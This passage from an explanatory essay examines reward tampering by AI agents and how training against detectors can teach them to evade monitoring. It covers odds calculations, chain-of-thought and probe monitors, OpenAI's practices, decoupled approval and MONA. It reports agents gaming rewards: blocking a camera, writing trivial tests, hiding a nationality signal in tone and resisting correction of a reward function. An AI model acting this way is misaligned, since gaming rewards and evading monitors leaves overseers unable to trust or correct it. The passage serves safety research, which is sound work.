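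Developers also use failed checks to decide what to change in the next run. MacDermott accepts that this is normal and can gradually produce models that suit the test, but he writes that in ordinary machine learning it is much less of a problem than training on the test directly. One reason is probably that the developer receives much less information. A failed check provides a few facts about one run, whereas the penalty in REALab gave the agent a score at each of roughly 100 million steps.

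### When is training against the detector worth it?

The drawback of holding a detector out of training is that the developer knows the agent cheats but doesn't use a signal that might stop it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that a company may be able to throw away only a few training runs if each one costs billions of dollars. A company that can afford just one run should care most about the chance that its first agent is honest, since it may have to deploy that agent even if the agent fails the check.

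The post uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to compare the options:

odds of honesty after a clean check = odds before × (how often honest agents pass ÷ how often tampering agents pass)

In the example, the penalty raises the odds before the check from 1.5 to 4, but it lowers the ratio in brackets from 18 to 1.125, so the final odds fall from 27 to 4.5. With other numbers, the penalty would be the better choice. If it left only 10 tampering agents in 1,000, the risk would be only 1% even if the check gave no information.

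That could happen if the developer applies the penalty early, while the model is too weak to get past the detector, and if the honest habits it learns at that stage persist. The post notes that some tests of character that work on children fail on adults. It doesn't settle the empirical question of whether honest habits last through long training.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* derives a condition for when training helps. The post is about scheming, where a model hides its misbehaviour from its developers, but the condition applies equally well to tampering. Suppose that 30 of 100 possible models are honest, 60 tamper in ways the detector can catch, and 10 tamper in ways it can't. If training eliminates the 60 without favouring either of the other groups, the chance of getting an honest model rises from 30% to 75% and the chance of getting an undetectable tamperer rises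 from 10% to 25%, a factor of 2.5 in both cases.

To keep the chance of an undetectable tamperer at 10%, training has to raise the ratio of honest models to undetectable tamperers from 3 to 9. Write R for the factor by which training multiplies this ratio. Training doesn't increase the chance of undetectable tampering if

R ≥ 1 + (share of detectable tamperers) / (share of honest models)

which is 1 + 60/30 = 3 here. The requirement gets stricter as the share of detectable tamperers grows. That may seem backwards, since more detections also mean more examples to learn from. But when tampering turns up in many separate versions of a model, there are more versions that training might turn into undetectable tamperers.

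If R is 1, training against the detector gives the same 75% and 25% as discarding flagged models and starting again. Training then takes less compute, but restarting keeps the detector more reliable. Training gives better results than restarting only if R is above 1, which means the agent also learns to tamper less in ways the detector can't catch. If R is below 1, the agent is mainly learning to evade detection.

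R is hard to determine. The post suggests training against some detectors and measuring the result with others that make different mistakes. One commenter doubts that developers have enough detectors of that kind, and warns that a company has a strong incentive to claim success once it has disabled the most obvious way of measuring failure. Another thinks training is reasonable for misbehaviour that happens often and does little harm each time, because developers learn nothing from seeing the same failure again. That seems right for familiar cheating, such as replacing a test function, where a developer can check the result independently. It is a poor argument for training against tampering that people would struggle to recognise without the detector.

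### Dividing the detectors

A developer with several detectors can train against some and hold out the rest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours this approach and argues that developers should be more open to using strong, varied detectors in training. It quotes Neel Nanda, who points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no basic reason why training on a model's outputs should be acceptable but training on its internal states never should be.

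Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to keep some way of checking the model that the developer hasn't trained on. A developer who trains on outputs can still examine the reasoning behind them, and one who also trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide it there too. Nanda answered that activations allow many different detectors, so when one kind of probe fails, another may still work.

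He is more comfortable with a probe that stays fixed throughout training than with one that researchers retrain every hundred steps or so. After training against a fixed probe, researchers can probably check the finished model with a new probe trained on it. Repeatedly retraining the probe would probably suppress cheating better, but it may also teach the model to stop representing the information in any form a probe can read.

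How well this works depends on how often the detectors miss the same tampering agents. In the example with the penalty, 160 tampering agents and 720 honest ones have no detections. Suppose the developer then checks them with a second detector that has never affected training and also flags 10% of honest agents. If it misses 5% of the tampering agents, 8 of them pass along with 648 honest agents. About 1.2% of the agents that pass are then tampering, compared with 3.6% when a single detector is held out.

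But the agents that reach the second detector have already learned to get past the first. If half of them get past the second as well, the risk is 11%. To match the 3.6%, the second detector must catch at least 85% of these agents. That depends on how different the two detectors are. Language model judges can share weaknesses, as in the coding experiments described earlier, so a second judge of the same type may be much less independent than it looks.

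Holding out both detectors would be safer still. If their errors were independent, an agent that passed both would have a 0.2% chance of tampering, though the developer would have to discard about half of all runs.

A held-out detector can also help improve training without a penalty. If it reveals that an agent has exploited a loophole, the developer can close that loophole before the next run. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also suggests having a judge describe the misbehaviour in general terms, then training the model on principles that rule out that whole class of misbehaviour. Both responses put less direct pressure on the agent to evade the detector than a penalty does, but they still use the detector's results to shape later models.

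### What developers do

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI outlined in September 2026. OpenAI recommends that graders penalise models that try to exploit their training environments, but that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning. It also recommends a live monitoring system that misses as little as possible and can automatically pause a run.

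OpenAI does train on reasoning in a method called deliberative alignment, where the model first learns to imitate examples of reasoning about safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that in the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage saw the output but not the reasoning. Anthropic's published method, Constitutional AI, also trains against a kind of detector, a reward model that rates the model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to produce the reward.

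OpenAI runs other detectors to raise alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. When an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Pausing a run puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty at every step, but if staff change the run and restart it, the alarms still influence which model emerges.

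A check before deployment is only useful if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, and setting limits beyond which work must stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. These evaluations are an attempt to measure the share of misbehaviour that a monitor misses after training, for which the example above used an invented number.

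Keeping a detector out of training also takes care. OpenAI has reported that graders accidentally had access to some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. The company found no easily measured effect on the rewards from those graders, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes these findings as moderately strong evidence against serious damage because they rule out a very large effect, but a smaller effect would be harder to notice.

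## What protects against tampering that no detector catches?

A penalty and a held-out check both depend on a detector that recognises the tampering. Another approach is to change how the agent learns so that it gains nothing extra from tampering, even if nobody notices. Uesato and colleagues developed one such method, decoupled approval, and tested it in the same room where their detector penalty failed.

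The method uses approval, the supervisor's score for an action's overall consequences. Because this score already covers future consequences, the learning algorithm can maximise the score for the current action and ignore later scores. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later, but it still gains if its current action distorts the score for that action.

The supervisor could score each action before the agent performs it, since tampering cannot change a score that has already arrived. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait.

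1. In state s, the agent's policy gives every possible action a probability. The agent uses these probabilities to pick an action a and then, independently, a second action k.
2. The agent performs a, and the world moves to state s′.
3. The agent asks the supervisor how good k would be in state s. The true answer is δ(s, k).
4. The agent reads the answer, including any corruption that a has caused.
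5. The learning algorithm uses the answer to make k more or less likely. It learns nothing about a.

In the earlier example of the personal assistant, an honest reply deserved 8 points and a manipulative one 3, but the manipulative reply had an even chance of putting the user in a generous mood. Suppose the mood adds 100 points and the assistant currently picks each reply half the time. In ordinary training, honest replies average 8 points and manipulative ones 53. With decoupled approval, the user is in a generous mood in a quarter of steps, whichever reply the question is about. Honest replies then average 33 points and manipulative ones 28. Both scores are too high, but the difference is still 5 points, so training favours honesty.

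### Why the corruption cancels

This works for any corruption that adds the same amount to every answer, and the proof is short. Let c(s′) be the amount added in state s′. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly, changes them at each step by a small multiple of

(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in state s, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make k more likely. The state s′ depends on a, and the agent picked k independently of a. The average of c(s′) × ∇ log π(k | s) is therefore the product of the two averages, and the average update is

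E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so no update can make every action more likely. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, however large it is, leaving the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval. If the agent asked about the action it was taking, k would equal a, the average would no longer split into two factors, and training would reinforce actions that tamper.

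Only the average cancels, though. A single answer about an honest reply might be 8 or 108, so heavy corruption makes learning noisier.

Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, needs an extra correction that gives more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. The policy changes during training, and whenever it favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Over a whole run, questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated answers, even though the agent chooses its action and its question independently at each step.

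Uesato's team tested decoupling in a small environment with two actions. One was worth 1 point of approval, and the other was worth none but could add 10 to the reported approval. With decoupling and the correction, the agent chose the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs with decoupling alone and in none without decoupling.

### Results in the apple-collecting task

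In Unlock Door, the standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and the agent trained against the detector tampered in 84% (see table).

| Method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning, without decoupling | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |

The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the secure-reward agent and earned almost as much. The simulated supervisor did nothing to discourage tampering. Removing the correction from decoupled Q-learning raised tampering from 12% to 19%.

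Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval, since tampering fell to 18% or 26% even without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues warn against assuming the same would happen elsewhere. An agent that considers only its current action is safe as long as the task doesn't lead it past an opportunity to tamper. Decoupling would matter more for an agent that could begin tampering with a single instruction to another program.

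The comparison with the detector is also somewhat unfair. The supervisor's scores came from the secure-reward agent's estimates of how good each action was, so they already contained a solution to the task. The agent trained against the detector had to learn a solution itself.

### Where the guarantee stops

A real supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of each action accurately. Decoupling makes this harder, because she has to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took. She would also have to answer a huge number of questions if training took as long as it did in REALab. However, Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

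The proof also assumes that the corruption does not depend on the question, which is false if an action raises only its own rating. Some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable, because no method can learn the true reward if corruption can take any form. But Uesato and colleagues think theirs is too strong for many real settings.

Suppose the assistant can either give a helpful reply, worth 8 points, or advertise a paid plan, worth 3. The advertisement persuades the user that recommending the plan is the best thing an assistant can do, so for that step she rates advertising 100 points higher. If the assistant advertises with probability q, she gives advertising an average of 3 + 100q points when asked to rate it, and she always gives helpful replies 8. Training therefore makes advertising rarer when q is below 5% and more common when q is above 5%.

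Decoupling still helps here, because without it the assistant would see 103 points for advertising from the start. Uesato and colleagues suspect that they could prove a weaker guarantee for agents that rarely choose such actions. However, a persuaded user usually stays persuaded for more than one step, so later questions about advertising would get the extra 100 points even when the assistant had just done something else. REALab provides little evidence about this danger, because moving a block cannot raise the answers to only one kind of question.

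### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe another method that relies on approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent receives

reward = immediate reward + the supervisor's estimate of how much the action helps later

and the learning algorithm maximises this sum alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also reinforces the earlier actions that made it possible. MONA cuts this link, so the agent gets no credit for an action that lets it cheat three steps later.

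Unlike decoupled approval, MONA uses feedback about the action the agent took, so a single action that misleads the supervisor can still earn a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they also show that it has an incentive to influence its current rating.

They tested the method on sensor tampering in a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

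An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. The supervisor's ratings favoured the right behaviour because they came from a policy that already did the task properly. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added random noise to the ratings. The agent then had to plan more than one step ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good results without tampering.

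The researchers also removed the ratings. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided tampering better than an agent with very noisy ratings. This suggests that the short horizon prevents the tampering, while the ratings make the agent competent. In another test, they started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training stopped it from doing so.

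Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the result using the original team's published data. In that data, the ordinary agent tampered in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the results of the original runs but don't come from new full-length training runs.

Heath also replaced the ideal ratings with learned ones. The best of these agents never tampered either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most of the settings only once. An agent that rarely manages to push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover how to block the camera, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence of protection.

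### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent can do better than its supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the ratings are the expected future returns of some expert policy, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But it won't learn a plan whose early steps look pointless to the supervisor. The researchers give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

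When the measured reward is faulty, a model that earns less of it can do the task better. In another experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but solved more of the real problems, although both models received the same feedback.

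MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. A designer should therefore choose steps small enough for the supervisor to evaluate accurately. With very capable agents, it may be hard to know how small the steps need to be.

The ratings must also reflect whether an action looks useful in advance, not its outcome. In a third experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ratings based on the summary itself, MONA produced a model that ignored nationality. When the researchers instead rated each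 summary by the decision a fixed model made from it, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was usually enough.

### Fixing or isolating the reward

An agent can also be indifferent to tampering because of how it scores its plans. In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores that outcome with the reward function it has now. If that function rewards diamonds, a plan to change it and then collect rocks scores badly, because the current function gives no points for rocks.

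Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested this in a gridworld where the agent could change the reward by pushing words around. A standard agent quickly learned to change the reward and collect the more plentiful rocks, while the agent that used its current reward function kept collecting diamonds.

The method requires access to the reward function, so the agent can find out what reward an imagined situation would earn. It also requires a way to stop the agent from protecting a faulty function against correction, as one type of agent did in the earlier rocks-and-diamonds example. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to protect its reward function if it plans as though that function will not change. In their gridworld, this agent lets the user correct its settings and then gathers diamonds.

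The result depends on further assumptions, such as that nobody else reacts to the reward function. If others did react, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Using the current reward function also doesn't prevent an agent from putting a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, because that leaves the function unchanged.

To use this method, the assistant would need a model of the user's present preferences that could evaluate imagined conversations. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The assistant would then have to predict how the user would have rated it without its influence. This is difficult, and the assistant might ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

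Physical isolation is a simpler protection, in which the designer puts the program that computes the reward, along with its inputs and output, where the agent cannot affect them. The secure-reward agent in REALab earned the highest return in the study, which shows what perfect isolation could achieve. Isolation is an obvious first step where it is possible, as with a test function that can run on a separate machine.

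However, the designer has to find every way the agent could tamper with the reward, just as they would to build a complete detector. Also, nobody can isolate an assistant from the user who rates it.

### Adding a penalty

Uesato and colleagues think that a detector works best alongside a training method like theirs. The penalty would discourage the tampering that the detector catches, and the training method would give the agent no reason to attempt tampering that the detector misses.

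If undetected tampering earns no more than honest work, the deterrence condition from earlier is satisfied even when the detector catches nothing. The agent also has less reason to learn to evade the detector, because it can avoid the penalty just as well by not tampering.

Simply adding the REALab detector to decoupled approval wouldn't deter tampering, though. That detector judged what the agent had just done, so a penalty subtracted from the supervisor's answer would depend on the action taken and not on the question put to the supervisor. It would therefore cancel out of the average update, just as the corruption does. Ending the episode wouldn't deter the agent either, because an agent that considers only its current score loses nothing when later steps are removed.

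The detector would instead have to predict whether the action in the question would involve tampering. Alternatively, the designer could apply the penalty separately to the action taken. The agent might then corrupt the penalty, as before, so the learning algorithm would have to reject any value that turned the penalty into a bonus.

A penalty could be most useful where the training method's assumptions fail. In the advertising example, training began to favour advertisements once the assistant chose them more than 5% of the time. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of questions about advertising and subtracts 20 points each time. Advertising then averages 100q − 15 points, so the limit rises from 5% to 23%. But if the detector completely misses one style of advertisement, the limit stays at 5% for an assistant that uses only that style.

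Uesato's team did not train an agent with both decoupled approval and the learned detector. The closest result in Unlock Door is for the secure-reward agent, which also had no incentive to tamper. The detector penalty made its accidental tampering rarer, with little loss of return. The good results in Seek-Avoid don't show how the combination performs with an imperfect detector, because the supervisor's scores there included a penalty for all tampering.

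The loan experiment combined MONA with an imperfect monitor, which penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agents quickly stopped triggering the monitor but conveyed nationality through the tone of their summaries instead. The MONA agents didn't trigger it either, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their decisions. This seems, at first sight, to be what Uesato and colleagues had hoped for.

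In one run, however, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can prevent a kind of cheating that a monitor misses, but it does not show that the monitor helped.

The learned ratings in Heath's pilot also included something like a tampering penalty. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent was doing the task as intended, another estimated the probability that it was cheating, and the rating was the first probability minus the second. The training was too short to show whether the subtraction helped.

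A clearer test would compare four agents on the same task: one with ordinary training, one with only the penalty, one with only the safer training method, and one with both. The detector would need to miss some forms of tampering that the agent could realistically discover, and the experimenters would need an independent measure of tampering, as in REALab.

Until someone has such results, a developer using decoupled approval or MONA has a reason to leave the penalty out. Neither method needs a detector during training, so the developer can keep the detector for the final check. Adding the penalty would weaken that check and might prevent only the small amount of tampering that remains.
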